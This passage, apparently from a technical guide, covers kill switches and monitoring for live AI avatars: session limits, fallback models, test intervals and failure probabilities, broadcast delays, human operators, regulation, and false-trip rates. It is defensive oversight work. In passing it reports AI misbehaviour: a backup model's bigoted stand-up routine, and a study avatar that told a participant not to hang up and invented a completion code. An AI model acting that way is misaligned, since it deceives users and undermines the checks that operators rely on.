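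If a fault begins at a random moment in a full-length session, the avatar will continue for another two and a half minutes on average, or about 375 words. The session limit is therefore poor protection against a single dangerous sentence, but much better protection against an avatar that has frozen or that someone has prompted to meow while the staff are asleep.

The limit works only if the avatar's own software can't extend it, so the supplier or the media server should time the session. Starting a new session should also require some action from a person. Otherwise, a web page that automatically reconnects whenever a session ends can keep the avatar running indefinitely, even if each session is limited to five minutes.

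A broadcaster has to plan around the session limit. Ava's appearance on *Morning Live* was longer than one session now allows, so either Runway gave the BBC a different limit or the production used more than one session. For a long item, the crew could start a second session off air and switch to it while a presenter is talking.

### The backup model in "Nothing, Forever"

"Nothing, Forever", an AI-generated animated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, began streaming on Twitch in December 2022. Language models from OpenAI wrote the dialogue around the clock. The characters performed scenes instead of answering questions, so they weren't avatars in the sense used here, but the operators also had too much dialogue to read all of it in advance.

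Vice's *AI-Generated ‘Seinfeld’ Show Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit* gives the makers' first account of the night of 5 February 2023. Their usual model, GPT-3 Davinci, began to fail, and the show cycled through empty rooms. To avoid going off the air, they switched to Curie, a less sophisticated OpenAI model. The main character then made transphobic and homophobic remarks in a stand-up routine, and Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days. Twitch gave no public reason, but the makers attributed the suspension to the routine.

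The creators of *Nothing, Forever* initially said that OpenAI's moderation tools had worked for Davinci and failed for Curie. Engadget's *The AI Seinfeld show 'Nothing, Forever' is back on Twitch* quotes their later correction that they had "mistakenly believed" they were using OpenAI's moderation system, and Gizmodo's *AI Seinfeld Show ‘Nothing, Forever’ Gets Un-Cancelled* also reports it.

It isn't clear whether the moderation check was missing only from the backup. 404 Media's *‘This…Is Horrible’: AI Seinfeld Fans Say It's Jumped the Shark* describes a fallback system without moderation. But the makers' correction refers to OpenAI's text models in general, so the show may have run for more than seven weeks without a check they thought it had.

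The correction changes the remedy, because the show would have needed a better check only if a check had misjudged the remarks. A fail-closed setting can't catch a missing check, since there is no timeout or error to trigger it. API7 documents a similar gap in its gateway, which doesn't screen uploaded or downloaded files even when the operator has attached a fail-closed guardrail, and its logs don't flag the omission.

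Every fallback path therefore needs the same checks as the main one. The surest way to do this is to put the check after the point where the paths join. The speech synthesiser would accept only text with a mark that the checker adds when it approves a sentence. If the checker were missing, no text would be marked and the synthesiser would produce no speech, whichever model wrote the text. Backup voices and backup rendering servers likewise need voice and picture checks after the point where the backup takes over.

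The show's makers also had a safer fallback, a spoof 1990s programme guide that sometimes filled the screen while the software generated new dialogue. They could have left it up until Davinci recovered. Before the show returned in March, they planned to add OpenAI's moderation service and were looking into a second system as a backup.

The show failed in another way in October 2023, when one character walked into a closed refrigerator over and over, in silence, for at least five days, 404 Media reported. The stream was still running, so a watchdog that monitored only the connection would not have fired. A watchdog also needs to monitor what viewers receive and, for example, stop the feed if the picture repeats or the sound disappears for several minutes.

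### Faults that stay hidden

A fail-safe design turns most breakdowns into false trips, which somebody notices. A few breakdowns stay hidden until the avatar produces something dangerous. The switch at the media server may be stuck letting the stream through, or an engineer may have left a guardrail in a test mode. In Databricks' "Log" mode, for example, a guardrail records its results without blocking anything, and if it fails, the text passes silently.

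Suppose hidden faults occur at a rate of λ an hour, and the operator tests the cut-off every T hours and repairs whatever the test finds. If λT is small, the chance of a fault between two tests is about λT. On average the fault begins halfway through the interval, so it disables the cut-off for half of that time. Industrial engineers call the result the average probability of failure on demand, or PFD:

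PFD ≈ λT / 2

If λ is 0.001 per hour, an invented figure that means one hidden fault in about six weeks, a weekly test (T = 168 hours) gives a risk of 0.001 × 168 / 2, or 8.4%, and a daily test gives 1.2%. The formula slightly overstates the risk when λT is not very small, so the exact weekly figure is 7.9%.

HSE calls the interval between tests critical for systems that detect few of their own faults. Testing a shutdown valve can mean interrupting production, but software can test an avatar's cut-off in seconds before each conversation. With Runway's five-minute session limit, the interval between tests (T) would be at most one-twelfth of an hour, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) would fall to about 0.004%, or one in 24,000. This assumes that the test uses the same switch as a real emergency and that a failed test prevents the session from starting.

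HSE uses probability of failure on demand (PFD) for systems that have to act no more than once a year, and failures per hour for those that act more often. A busy avatar could need its cut-off every day. With weekly tests and a PFD of 8.4%, the cut-off would then fail to trip about 31 times a year, or fewer if somebody noticed the first failure and repaired the fault early.

### Adding a second channel

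An operator can add a second cut-off, so that the avatar stays on the air only if both fail. At t hours after a test, each channel has a probability of about λt of being broken. If they fail independently, the probability that both are broken is (λt)². Averaging this over the interval gives

PFD ≈ (λT)² / 3

This is larger than the square of λT/2 because both channels' chances of being broken are highest at the same time, just before the next test.

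The improvement depends on the two channels failing for different reasons. If a fraction β of each channel's faults also disables the other, a common approximation is

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

The first term covers separate faults and the second covers common causes. The table uses λ = 0.001 and, in the last row, β = 10%.

| Arrangement | Weekly tests | Daily tests |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 8.4% | 1.2% |
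| Two independent channels | 0.94% | 0.019% |
| Two channels with 10% common causes | 1.6% | 0.14% |

With daily tests, common causes make the pair about seven times as likely to fail as two independent channels. These shared causes account for nearly all the remaining risk, so a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help.

An operator who buys both channels from one supplier can easily overlook common causes of failure. OpenAI's *Outage affecting text-davinci-003, Curie models, and DALL-E* (2023) records that on 9 May 2023 one fault affected both the Curie models and text-davinci-003, the later version of Davinci. OpenAI reported the fault resolved 19 minutes after the first notice, but an operator who kept Curie as a backup for text-davinci-003 could have lost both.

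HSE lists power, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and staff among the things two protective systems may share. An avatar's two channels could depend on the same cloud account or password, or receive the same faulty update. Yepic AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) warns against using the same model, credentials and network path for the conversation and the emergency controls. Databricks suggests pointing all guardrails of the same type at a single evaluator, which puts their records in one place. This makes the guardrails easier to improve, but a fault in the evaluator would affect them all.

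Two checkers that use the same language model tend to fail together. An outage stops both, and a dangerous sentence that one misses will probably get past the other. If each checker misses 10% of dangerous sentences, two independent checkers would both miss 1%, while two identical ones would still miss 10%. Giving checkers that share a model different instructions might lower that 10% somewhat.

An operator may not realise that two products use the same model. Cloudflare's guardrails run on Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety model from Meta, according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*. Other companies can build on that model too. Different models can also be related. StreamGuard, for example, may have picked up some mistakes from its Qwen3Guard judge. A list of banned terms or a language detector is a more independent check to pair with a judge model, although it covers fewer kinds of fault.

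The PFD formulas cover breakdowns and leave out misjudgements by a classifier that is working as designed. If the classifier wrongly passes a sentence that recommends pennyroyal without a warning, it will probably pass the sentence again after the daily test, because nothing has broken and there is nothing to repair. When a cut-off's machinery has a given PFD and its working classifier misses a fraction m of dangerous sentences, the overall proportion missed is

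PFD + (1 − PFD) × m

With m at 10%, weekly tests of a single channel give 17.6%, daily tests 11.1% and hourly tests just over 10%. Testing the machinery more than hourly would gain almost nothing, so the operator would do better to improve the classifier.

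## Human operators and the authority to stop a live feed

The main reason to have a person watching as well is that people and classifiers make different mistakes. A gardener like Mark Lane would notice that Ava had recommended pennyroyal without mentioning the danger to pets. But people react more slowly than software, and radio and television stations have long allowed for this by broadcasting live programmes a few seconds late.

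### The delay and the dump button

A broadcast delay stores the programme as it happens and plays it to the audience shortly afterwards, while an operator listens to the live version. If a caller swears, the operator presses a "dump" button, which deletes a stretch of the stored programme before it goes out.

Most delays last a few seconds. Eventide's *BD500 Operator's Manual* describes a radio unit that stores eight seconds of sound. Eventide's *BD600+ Broadcast Profanity Delay Operator's Manual* (2017) describes a later model that can store up to 80 seconds. Its safe minimum is four seconds by default, and its dump button can delete between one and ten seconds.

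Suppose a station uses an eight-second delay and a four-second dump. A caller swears, and the operator presses the button two seconds later. The dump has to remove the newest four seconds, because they contain the word. The audience hears the four older seconds still in the delay, then whatever the caller says after the button press, with only a small jump in the conversation to show the edit.

The delay has shrunk to four seconds, and a second dump would leave the station live with no protection. The unit rebuilds the delay by playing the programme slightly more slowly than it arrives, for instance by lengthening the pauses. If it played 5% slower, it would take 80 seconds to recover the missing four. Eventide's unit can also operate a switch that keeps callers off the air until the delay is long enough again. A broadcaster could use the same switch to hold back an avatar.

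The delay unit also has a panic button, which discards all the stored audio and plays a jingle or silence while the delay refills. This filler is the closest thing in radio to an avatar's holding screen.

Eventide's delay unit fails open. If it loses power, a relay connects its input directly to its output, so the station stays on the air without a delay. That makes sense for a radio station, where dead air is a bigger problem than an occasional swearword. An avatar's operator would need another switch after the delay unit to show the holding screen if the delay disappears.

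A delay on the sound also gives the operator no extra time to cut the picture. CBS delayed the sound of the 2004 Super Bowl by five seconds to catch bad language, according to the judgment in *CBS Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission*. At the end of the half-time show, Justin Timberlake tore away part of Janet Jackson's costume, and viewers saw her bare breast for nine-sixteenths of a second, according to a later ruling reproduced in TheWrap's *Full Appeals Court Ruling on Super Bowl Fine*. An avatar's operator has to delay sound and picture by the same amount anyway, to keep the lips in time with the words.

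### How long a person needs

In laboratory tests, people typically press a button about 0.2 seconds after a simple light or sound they are expecting. Choosing between several responses takes longer, and judging the meaning of a sentence takes longer still.

Let R be the time from the first bad word to the button press, and d the number of seconds that the dump deletes. The dump removes the whole of the bad passage only if

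R ≤ d

and the delay itself has to be at least as long as d.

A swearword meets this condition. If the operator takes half a second to hear it and 1.5 seconds to decide and press the button, R is 2 seconds, well within a four-second dump.

Missing warnings are much harder to catch. "Pennyroyal is very good at keeping flies away" takes 3.2 seconds to say at Ava's pace. The warning might be in the next sentence, so the operator has to listen for another four seconds. Deciding and pressing takes two more, which makes R 9.2 seconds. A four-second dump would leave the recommendation on the air and delete only what followed it. Eventide's longest setting, ten seconds, would be just long enough.

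Storing 80 seconds would not help by itself, because each press still deletes at most ten. To delete more, the operator would have to press repeatedly or use the panic button.

An ordinary customer call has no such delay, so an operator who takes two seconds to react lets five words through. The operator can still cut off the rest of the answer and take over the conversation, but only an automatic check can reliably stop the first words.

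### Staying alert

These figures hold only if the operator is paying attention. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small, regular jumps. They had to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened about a dozen times in half an hour. The share of double jumps they caught fell by roughly 10 to 15% within the first half-hour, and more slowly after that.

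An avatar's faults may be far rarer than Mackworth's double jumps. At the earlier figures of 2,000 sentences a day and one dangerous sentence in 10,000, the operator would wait five days on average for a dangerous sentence. People generally miss more when there is less to find. Ava's six minutes on *Morning Live* were too short for this to matter much, but it would matter a great deal to someone watching a shop's avatar overnight.

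Trained television staff make mistakes too. *Joint Comments of Fox Television Stations, Inc., CBS Broadcasting Inc., NBC Universal* (2006), a submission to the American broadcasting regulator from Fox, CBS, NBC Universal and NBC Telemundo, reports that the delay at the 2003 Billboard Music Awards blocked one expletive but two more went out seconds later. It also describes an employee who cut part of a song after mistaking an innocent word for an expletive. The networks were arguing against heavy fines for indecency, so they had good reason to stress how hard the job is.

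The BBC made a similar mistake with far more time available. On 22 February 2026 it showed the BAFTA film awards with a delay of about two hours, as RTÉ's *BBC breached editorial standards with BAFTA slur broadcast* (2026) reports. John Davidson, a campaigner who has Tourette's syndrome, had involuntarily shouted a racial slur while two actors were presenting an award. The BBC's complaints unit accepted that the staff monitoring the event had not heard or recognised the word, which was very indistinct (BBC, 2026). When the word came up again about ten minutes later, they recognised it and cut it immediately.

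A long delay therefore helps only if somebody notices the fault. At least one viewer did, and complained while the programme was still on air. The production team learned what the word was shortly after the first award went out, but was unsure whether it was audible on the recording. The BBC did not decide to take the programme off iPlayer, its streaming service, until about 9.30 the next morning. The complaints unit called the late removal a serious mistake, because people who had read about the slur overnight could listen for it.

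The BBC is reviewing how its staff monitor the broadcast and social media during major live events. An avatar's operator could easily monitor viewers' reactions too, by giving them a button that reports a bad answer straight to the person on duty. The cut-off should also withdraw any recording of the answer.

### One person and many feeds

Television networks assign several operators to one programme. Fox used four operating positions for its network shows, according to the 2006 submission. A company with avatars on its website would more likely want one person to watch several conversations.

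Suppose one operator watches 20 avatars, looking at each for three seconds in turn. A full round takes a minute, so a fault that starts at a random moment goes unseen for nearly half a minute on average. In that time, the avatar speaks about 70 words. Listening doesn't help much, since nobody can follow 20 voices at once.

Triggers can instead select which conversations the operator reads. If a trigger flags one conversation in a hundred, the operator can ignore the other 99 and read the flagged one properly. The operator then adds judgement but can no longer catch what the trigger misses, so the two are no longer independent channels. A reasonable compromise is to also show the operator a random sample of unflagged conversations.

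Companies are tempted to spread operators thinly because staff are expensive. Fox's head of engineering estimated that delay equipment for 35 local stations would cost $3.5 million and last five years, while staffing two positions at each station to run it would cost about $16 million a year. Per station, that is about $457,000 a year for staff and $20,000 for equipment. Fox didn't want to pay for either and may have overstated the costs, but even at half the estimate, staff would still account for most of the total.

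### Having the authority and using it

An operator who notices a fault in time may still not stop the feed. On 28 June 2025 the BBC streamed a performance by the punk duo Bob Vylan at the Glastonbury festival, in which the singer led a chant of "death, death to the IDF" (the Israeli military). Staff monitoring the stream put warnings on the screen but did not cut the feed.

Tim Davie, the BBC's director-general, told a committee of MPs in a letter that some of the 550 people working for the BBC at Glastonbury had the authority to end Bob Vylan's live stream "after appropriate consideration", and could have called for advice from elsewhere. BBC News' *BBC staff at Glastonbury had power to cut Vylan feed* reports the letter and quotes the BBC's chairman, who called the decision not to cut the stream "unquestionably an error of judgement". A BBC source told LBC that taking down the stream was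 not as simple as pressing a button. Bob Vylan's chant then stayed on iPlayer for another five hours.

The BBC had made the decision harder before the festival began. It had classed Bob Vylan as one of seven high-risk acts that were still acceptable for live streaming (BBC News, *Kneecap Glastonbury gig 'higher risk' than Bob Vylan, BBC says*). It had also decided that on-screen warnings would be enough and the stream didn't need a delay (Del Fabbro, 2025, *BBC will no longer live stream ‘high risk’ music acts*). The people on duty therefore had a plan for showing warnings but apparently no clear rule for when warnings were no longer enough.

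Judging whether remarks break a broadcaster's rules is difficult during a performance, and nobody could do it in detail in five seconds. The BBC's complaints unit later examined Bob Vylan's remarks against the BBC's rules on harm and offence, impartiality and incitement, and found a breach only of the first, according to BBC News' *BBC partly upholds complaints over Bob Vylan set*.

Afterwards the BBC changed its rules in three ways, according to the broadcasting trade body IBC. It will no longer show high-risk music performances live, it will always have editorial advisers on site at major festivals, and it will give staff more detailed guidance on when to withdraw a stream. The third change is the most useful for avatars. An operator can list the few faults, such as hate speech or advice that could poison someone, for which the person on duty must stop the feed at once without consulting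 anyone. For any other fault, that person has time to ask first.

The person on duty should also know that the company won't punish them for stopping the feed in good faith, even if the stop proves unnecessary. Someone who expects blame will tend to wait until they are certain, which is too late to cut off the avatar's sentence.

### The Kuaishou attack

On the night of 22 December 2025, attackers flooded Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, with pornographic and violent live streams. They broadcast prerecorded videos from accounts run by automated software, and nothing in reports of the attack suggests that the videos conversed with viewers. Although this was not an avatar failure, it is relevant because harmful streams appeared faster than people could close them.

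The security firm Qi-Anxin counted about 17,000 such accounts and said the attack lasted 90 minutes, according to *AI-powered cyberattack on Kuaishou exposes need to bolster defenses* (Li, 2025). TechNode's *Kuaishou hit by cyberattack that floods live streams with illegal content* (2025) reports that dozens of posts appeared every second and that people did most of the platform's reviewing. Some streams reportedly drew tens of thousands of viewers. Asia News Network's *‘Has Kuaishou gone mad?’* quotes a user's complaint that reporting the streams was useless.

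The number of reviewers needed to keep up is the number of posts per second multiplied by the seconds each review takes. At 30 posts a second and ten seconds per review, that is 300 people working without a pause. Two hundred reviewers would clear only 20 posts a second, so the queue would grow by ten every second. After ten minutes, 6,000 posts would be waiting, and a new one would stay up for five minutes before anyone looked at it. These figures are invented, apart from the "dozens", but with any shortage of reviewers the queue keeps growing for as long as the attack continues.

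Kuaishou eventually stopped the attack by shutting down live streaming on the whole platform, and by midnight the legitimate streams had gone too. Live streaming had brought in 27% of the company's revenue in the previous quarter, according to Caixin Global's *Kuaishou halts livestreams after moderation failure floods platform with explicit content* (2025), so the shutdown was expensive.

A more selective control might have caused less damage. Many of the accounts were newly registered, so suspending all new accounts at once could have stopped much of the attack while established sellers continued.

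A company with hundreds of avatars could face the same problem without an attacker. If the avatars all use the same model and instructions, one bad update may make them all give dangerous advice at once, and staff would be no better able to close them one by one. The company needs a single command that suspends every avatar on a given version, and a person on duty who is allowed to use it.

### What the law requires

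Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 adds that an organisation using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a time limit for the stop or requires it to be automatic.

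These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring or marking exams. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Even then, the duties will not cover most avatars, because answering gardening questions or selling printers is not a high-risk use.

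China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five government agencies issued them. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. AI companions are the clearest example. Article 2 limits the rules to services offered to the public within China. Customer service is exempt if it provides no ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

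The table applies both laws to four kinds of avatar, assuming that the operator offers each one to the public in the place concerned.

| Avatar | EU AI Act, Article 14 | China's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening expert on television | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Sales or support assistant | Not covered | Not covered, unless it provides ongoing emotional interaction |
| Interviewer that ranks job applicants | Covered from December 2027 | Probably not covered |
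| Companion | Usually not covered | Covered |

The Chinese measures contain two duties that are close to a cut-off. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Article 13 requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and respond to them, and Article 19 requires them to give users a convenient way to leave. The second duty lets users end a conversation when they want to, but it doesn't protect a user who trusts a dangerous answer.

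It is unclear whether the duty to respond requires a person to take over the conversation, because a safety message or a helpline number could also count as a response. A provider of companion avatars in China should therefore take advice on the exact wording of Article 13 before leaving a service unattended.

China's internet regulator has also consulted on separate draft rules for "digital virtual humans". *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes them as filling a gap between rules on conversation and rules on physical robots. If the draft rules take effect, they may cover the sales avatars that the July measures mostly leave out.

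## How often cut-offs miss and how often they fire by mistake

An operator deciding how strict to make a trigger needs to know how often it fails to fire when it should and how often it fires by mistake. Published figures on either rate for avatars in regular use are hard to find, if they exist. The closest evidence comes from a research dataset of avatar calls and from systems built for other purposes.

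### Avatars with the public

An avatar at the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library talks to hundreds of visitors a day without staff supervision. In *The Living Library*, Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues (2026) describe a life-size Roosevelt on an LED wall and three layers of checks on what he says: pattern matching, a small classifier that runs in the background, and a review of the output in parallel with the speech. All three fail open, so a safety check never stalls the avatar. Wang and colleagues chose to describe what they learned from running the exhibit instead of reporting a controlled benchmark.

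More detailed figures come from *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026), a collection of 200 recorded video calls between people and avatars, totalling 37 hours. Two commercial suppliers, Tavus and HeyGen, provided the avatars' faces, and language models made by Meta and OpenAI generated their words. Each call followed one of four scenarios: a casual chat, a job interview, planning a birthday party, or making up a story together. The researchers paid participants $5 each. Participants did not know beforehand that they would be talking to software, but four in five said they realised within ten seconds.

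The average delay before a reply was 3.79 seconds, but the longest was more than 36. A trigger that treats ten seconds of silence as a breakdown would have cut off an avatar that was slow but still working.

Barrington and colleagues found that the avatars largely kept to their tasks. The main failure was that they could not end calls. An avatar would say it was leaving and then stay, which often led to a long exchange of goodbyes. One told the participant not to hang up and invented a completion code, which participants needed to claim their payment. Two others suddenly switched language, one to Spanish and one to German. If both switches happened in the released calls, they affected 1% of conversations, or about one in 2,200 of the avatars' turns. The researchers mention these faults as examples, so the total may be higher.

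After the calls, software transcribed the recordings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reviewed each transcript against a written policy, much as a judge model would. It rejected 131 of 263 recordings. The researchers then reviewed the rejections by hand and reinstated 68 (52%).

The other 63 rejections stood, which left the 200 recordings in the dataset. GPT-4o had rejected 34% of the conversations that people considered fit to publish. A cut-off that behaved the same way would interrupt about a third of good conversations.

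A live cut-off would probably do better, because GPT-4o was applying the rules for a public dataset. The most common reason for rejection, in 81 recordings, was shared personal information, and a shop wouldn't normally cut off a customer for giving an address. Only three recordings were rejected as off topic. The review also covered both speakers and took place after the call, when the software could read the whole conversation. The review doesn't give a miss rate, which would have required people to check the 132 approved transcripts as well.

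The causes of the mistakes are more useful to an operator than the percentage. GPT-4o treated what the avatars said about themselves as personal information. The avatars had instructions to pose as human, and the job interviewer had to pick a name, so these details described no real person. GPT-4o also mistook events in the made-up stories for sensitive personal matters. Barrington and colleagues suggest applying separate rules to the avatar and the human in future. A live trigger likewise needs to take into account who is speaking and whether the script calls for fiction.

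### Other systems that act on live speech and video

Ross Video, which sells television studio equipment, reports far fewer errors for software that lets presenters change cameras and graphics by talking. The software combines speech recognition with a program that maps phrases to commands (Lennon and Doyle, 2025, *Voice-Activated Live Production*). It ran for eight hours during a live election broadcast. *AI in Live Production* (Doyle) reports that it detected 351 phrases and 42 valid triggers, with no false positives and two misses.

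If the two misses are in addition to the 42, the software caught 42 of 44 commands, or 95%. If the other 309 phrases were ordinary speech, the software mistook none of them for commands, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true error rate of nearly 1%. The whole process took about 0.4 seconds, which would fit within the 0.6 seconds of lead time in the earlier example.

These figures come from a supplier, and the task is easier than catching dangerous speech from an avatar. Presenters want the software to recognise their commands, and they use ones it has been set up for. A dangerous sentence from an avatar can take almost any form, and some users will be trying to get one past the check. Still, the results suggest that a narrow rule can work well on live television. An operator might expect similar reliability from a trigger that detects a producer saying "cut the avatar", but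 not from one that assesses medical advice.

Platforms for human live streams cut feeds on a much larger scale. TikTok suspended 8,074,632 live sessions in the second quarter of 2023, or 1.5% of the total, according to its *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Users successfully appealed against 252,045 of the suspensions, about 3.1%. The true share of mistakes may be higher, because some people don't bother to appeal once the stream is over.

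By the last quarter of 2025 the number of suspensions had risen to 42.8 million, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026). TikTok restored 3.75 million live sessions in the same period. If these were all sessions it had suspended, it reversed 8.8% of its suspensions. But the article reports the restored sessions alongside penalties for breaking the rules on earning money, so the two figures may not cover the same sessions.

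Reversal rates depend heavily on which decisions people review. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that online platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested. People mostly contest decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate across all decisions is probably much lower. The 52% in DeepSpeak-Agentic doesn't have this bias, because DeepSpeak-Agentic reviewed rejections without waiting for complaints.

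Companies may also publish a single accuracy figure. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that the company's EU moderation was 99.2% accurate across all kinds of content in the first half of 2025. When faults are rare, a figure like this can make a system look better than it is.

### Why most cuts can be wrong

Suppose an avatar holds 10,000 conversations and goes off script in 50 of them. A cut-off that never fires is correct in the other 9,950, so it is 99.5% accurate even though it catches none of the 50 failures.

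Now suppose the cut-off detects 95% of the conversations that go off script and wrongly interrupts 2% of the others. It makes about 47 correct cuts (95% of 50) and 199 wrong ones (2% of 9,950), so only 19% of its cuts are justified. Its accuracy is 98.0%, lower than that of the cut-off that never fires, even though it catches nearly every fault.

In general, if a fraction p of conversations go off script, the cut-off detects a fraction d of those, and it wrongly interrupts a fraction f of the rest, then

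share of cuts that are justified = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table keeps d at 95% and f at 2%, and changes only how often the avatar misbehaves.

| Off-script conversations in 10,000 | Correct cuts | Wrong cuts | Share of cuts justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| 50 | 47 | 199 | 19% |
| 5 | 5 | 200 | 2% |

When an avatar misbehaves less often, a smaller share of cuts are justified, even if the cut-off itself hasn't changed. An operator who improves the prompt and sees that share fall from 71% to 19% may wrongly conclude that the cut-off has got worse.

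If 50 in 10,000 conversations have a fault, halving the false-trip rate would prevent about 100 wrong cuts, while perfect detection would add only two or three correct ones. The false-trip rate would have to fall to 0.48%, about one fault-free conversation in 210, for half of all cuts to be correct.

The same effect appeared among real users of Ash, a text-based mental-health app. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to find conversations in which users had mentioned suicide or self-harm. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts and found such content in six, or 1%. The judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 0.8%, but almost half of its flags were wrong. With only six real cases, the true detection rate could be well below 100%.

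This judge audited past conversations, while Ash's separate classifier checks live ones. The judge flagged 800 of 20,000 conversations, and the live classifier had detected 456 of those. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 as real cases. The classifier therefore missed 80 of 536 real cases, or 15%, if all 456 detections were correct, and a larger share if some were false alarms.

One user had invented a code of shapes and colours to refer to self-harm and the strength of the urge. When the user wrote only in the code, the classifier did not fire because the messages contained nothing explicit. An avatar's trigger could miss a fault in the same way if it checks each sentence without considering the earlier conversation.

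The classifier's misses did less harm than they might have, because Ash itself gave crisis information in 77 of the 80 conversations. Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The figures are also about what users said, so an operator can't use them to estimate how often an avatar's own answers go wrong.

### How small errors add up

Every check in a conversation is another chance for a false trip, as with the classifiers that score each token. If each check has a probability e of firing by mistake, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false trip in n checks is

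1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a trigger checks every sentence and wrongly fires on 0.1% of harmless ones, it has a 9.5% chance of interrupting a harmless call of 100 sentences. That is a realistic length, since the avatars in DeepSpeak-Agentic said an average of 987 words per call, or about 99 sentences of ten words.

To keep false trips to 2% of conversations, as in the example above, the trigger could fire wrongly on only about one harmless sentence in 5,000. Adding triggers makes this target harder to meet. Five separate checks on each of 100 sentences make 500 checks, and if each check had a 0.1% chance of firing wrongly, they would interrupt 39% of conversations.

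Errors are rarely independent, though. Someone who asks Ava about slug pellets will probably use the word "poison" several times, and a trigger that fires wrongly on it once is likely to do so again. False trips are then concentrated in fewer conversations, and the share of conversations affected falls below 9.5%. The affected customers get a worse service, because if they start again they will probably ask about slugs again and risk the same false trip. False trips can also affect one group of users more than others. OpenAI's voice classifier, for example, fired wrongly somewhat more often in languages other than English.

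Repeated checks can also reduce misses. Suppose a trigger catches 80% of off-topic sentences and Ava spends four sentences on football. If the errors are independent, the chance that the trigger misses all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This helps with digressions, where the first sentence does little harm, but not with the advice to rub pennyroyal into a dog's bedding, because the trigger has only one chance to stop that sentence.

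An operator can also run the same check several times and count votes. In the audit of Ash, the judge checked each conversation four times. In September 2025, Stamatis and colleagues followed up every conversation it flagged at least once, and in December only those it flagged at least three times. Clinicians found no suicide or self-harm content in 84% of the September conversations they reviewed, compared with 49% in December. The samples came from different months, so the vote may not explain the whole difference, but it probably explains much of it. On an avatar, the four runs would have to happen at the same time to avoid using up the lead time, and they would need four times as much computing as one run.

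### When a cut is worth its cost

An operator can set a threshold by comparing the costs of the two errors. Let F be the cost of a false trip, M the cost of a missed one, and p the estimated probability that there is a real problem. If the cut-off fires, the expected cost is (1 − p)F, because it may have interrupted a good answer. If it doesn't fire, the expected cost is pM. The cut-off should therefore fire when

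pM > (1 − p)F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

The shopping avatar that sold $2,500 worth of printers and other goods in two hours averaged about $21 a minute. If a false trip loses five minutes of sales, F is about $100. If a digression about football costs $10 in lost attention and a false promise of a 90% discount costs $5,000, the threshold is 100/110, or 91%, for football and 100/5,100, or 2%, for the discount, so the same stream needs a much more sensitive trigger for the discount than for football.

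Harm in a health conversation is hard to quantify, but the rule depends only on the ratio of M to F. If dangerous advice about combining two medicines is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary interruption, the avatar should stop when the probability that its advice is dangerous reaches 0.1%.

For someone in distress, a missed fault may be only four times as bad as a blank screen, which raises the threshold to 20%. A better safe state lowers the threshold. If a nurse takes over within seconds and this makes a false trip one-tenth as harmful, the ratio rises to 40 and the threshold falls to 2.4%.

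| Situation | M divided by F | Cut when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping avatar talks about football | 0.1 | 91% |
| Shopping avatar promises a 90% discount | 50 | 2% |
| Health avatar advises on combining medicines | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Distressed user, blank screen after the cut | 4 | 20% |
| Distressed user, nurse takes over | 40 | 2.4% |

The ratios are invented, and people will disagree about them, particularly in health. If a company writes them down, its staff can at least argue about them before the avatar goes live.

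By the same rule, a cut-off can be worth having even when most of its cuts are wrong. In the example with 10,000 conversations, the 199 wrong cuts cause a total loss of 199F, and the 47.5 correct ones (before rounding) prevent a loss of 47.5M. The cut-off is therefore worth having if M is more than about 4.2 times F. It would be worth using against false discounts but would do more harm than good against football. Stamatis and colleagues made a similar choice when they set their judge to favour catching real cases over avoiding false alarms, which is sensible when a wrong flag takes only a few minutes of a clinician's time.

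The Roosevelt exhibit's checks put more weight on keeping the conversation going. That may be reasonable when the most likely mistake is mentioning something that happened after Roosevelt's death, but it is harder to justify if the avatar could make a hateful remark to a school group.

The p in the rule has to be a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of good and bad conversations, and it gives a new one a score of 0.9. In that balanced set, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that something is wrong. If only one conversation in 200 goes wrong in use, the odds have to be multiplied by 1/199:

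9 × 1/199 = 0.045

The corrected probability of a fault is 4.3%. An operator who read the score as a probability would think there was a 90% chance of a fault and cut Ava off for a trivial reason. The correction assumes that the classifier's scores were accurate on the balanced set and that faulty and fault-free conversations each look the same in use as they did in that set. Operators can check the corrected figure by collecting real conversations with similar scores and counting how many were faulty.

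### A false trip that nobody could undo in time

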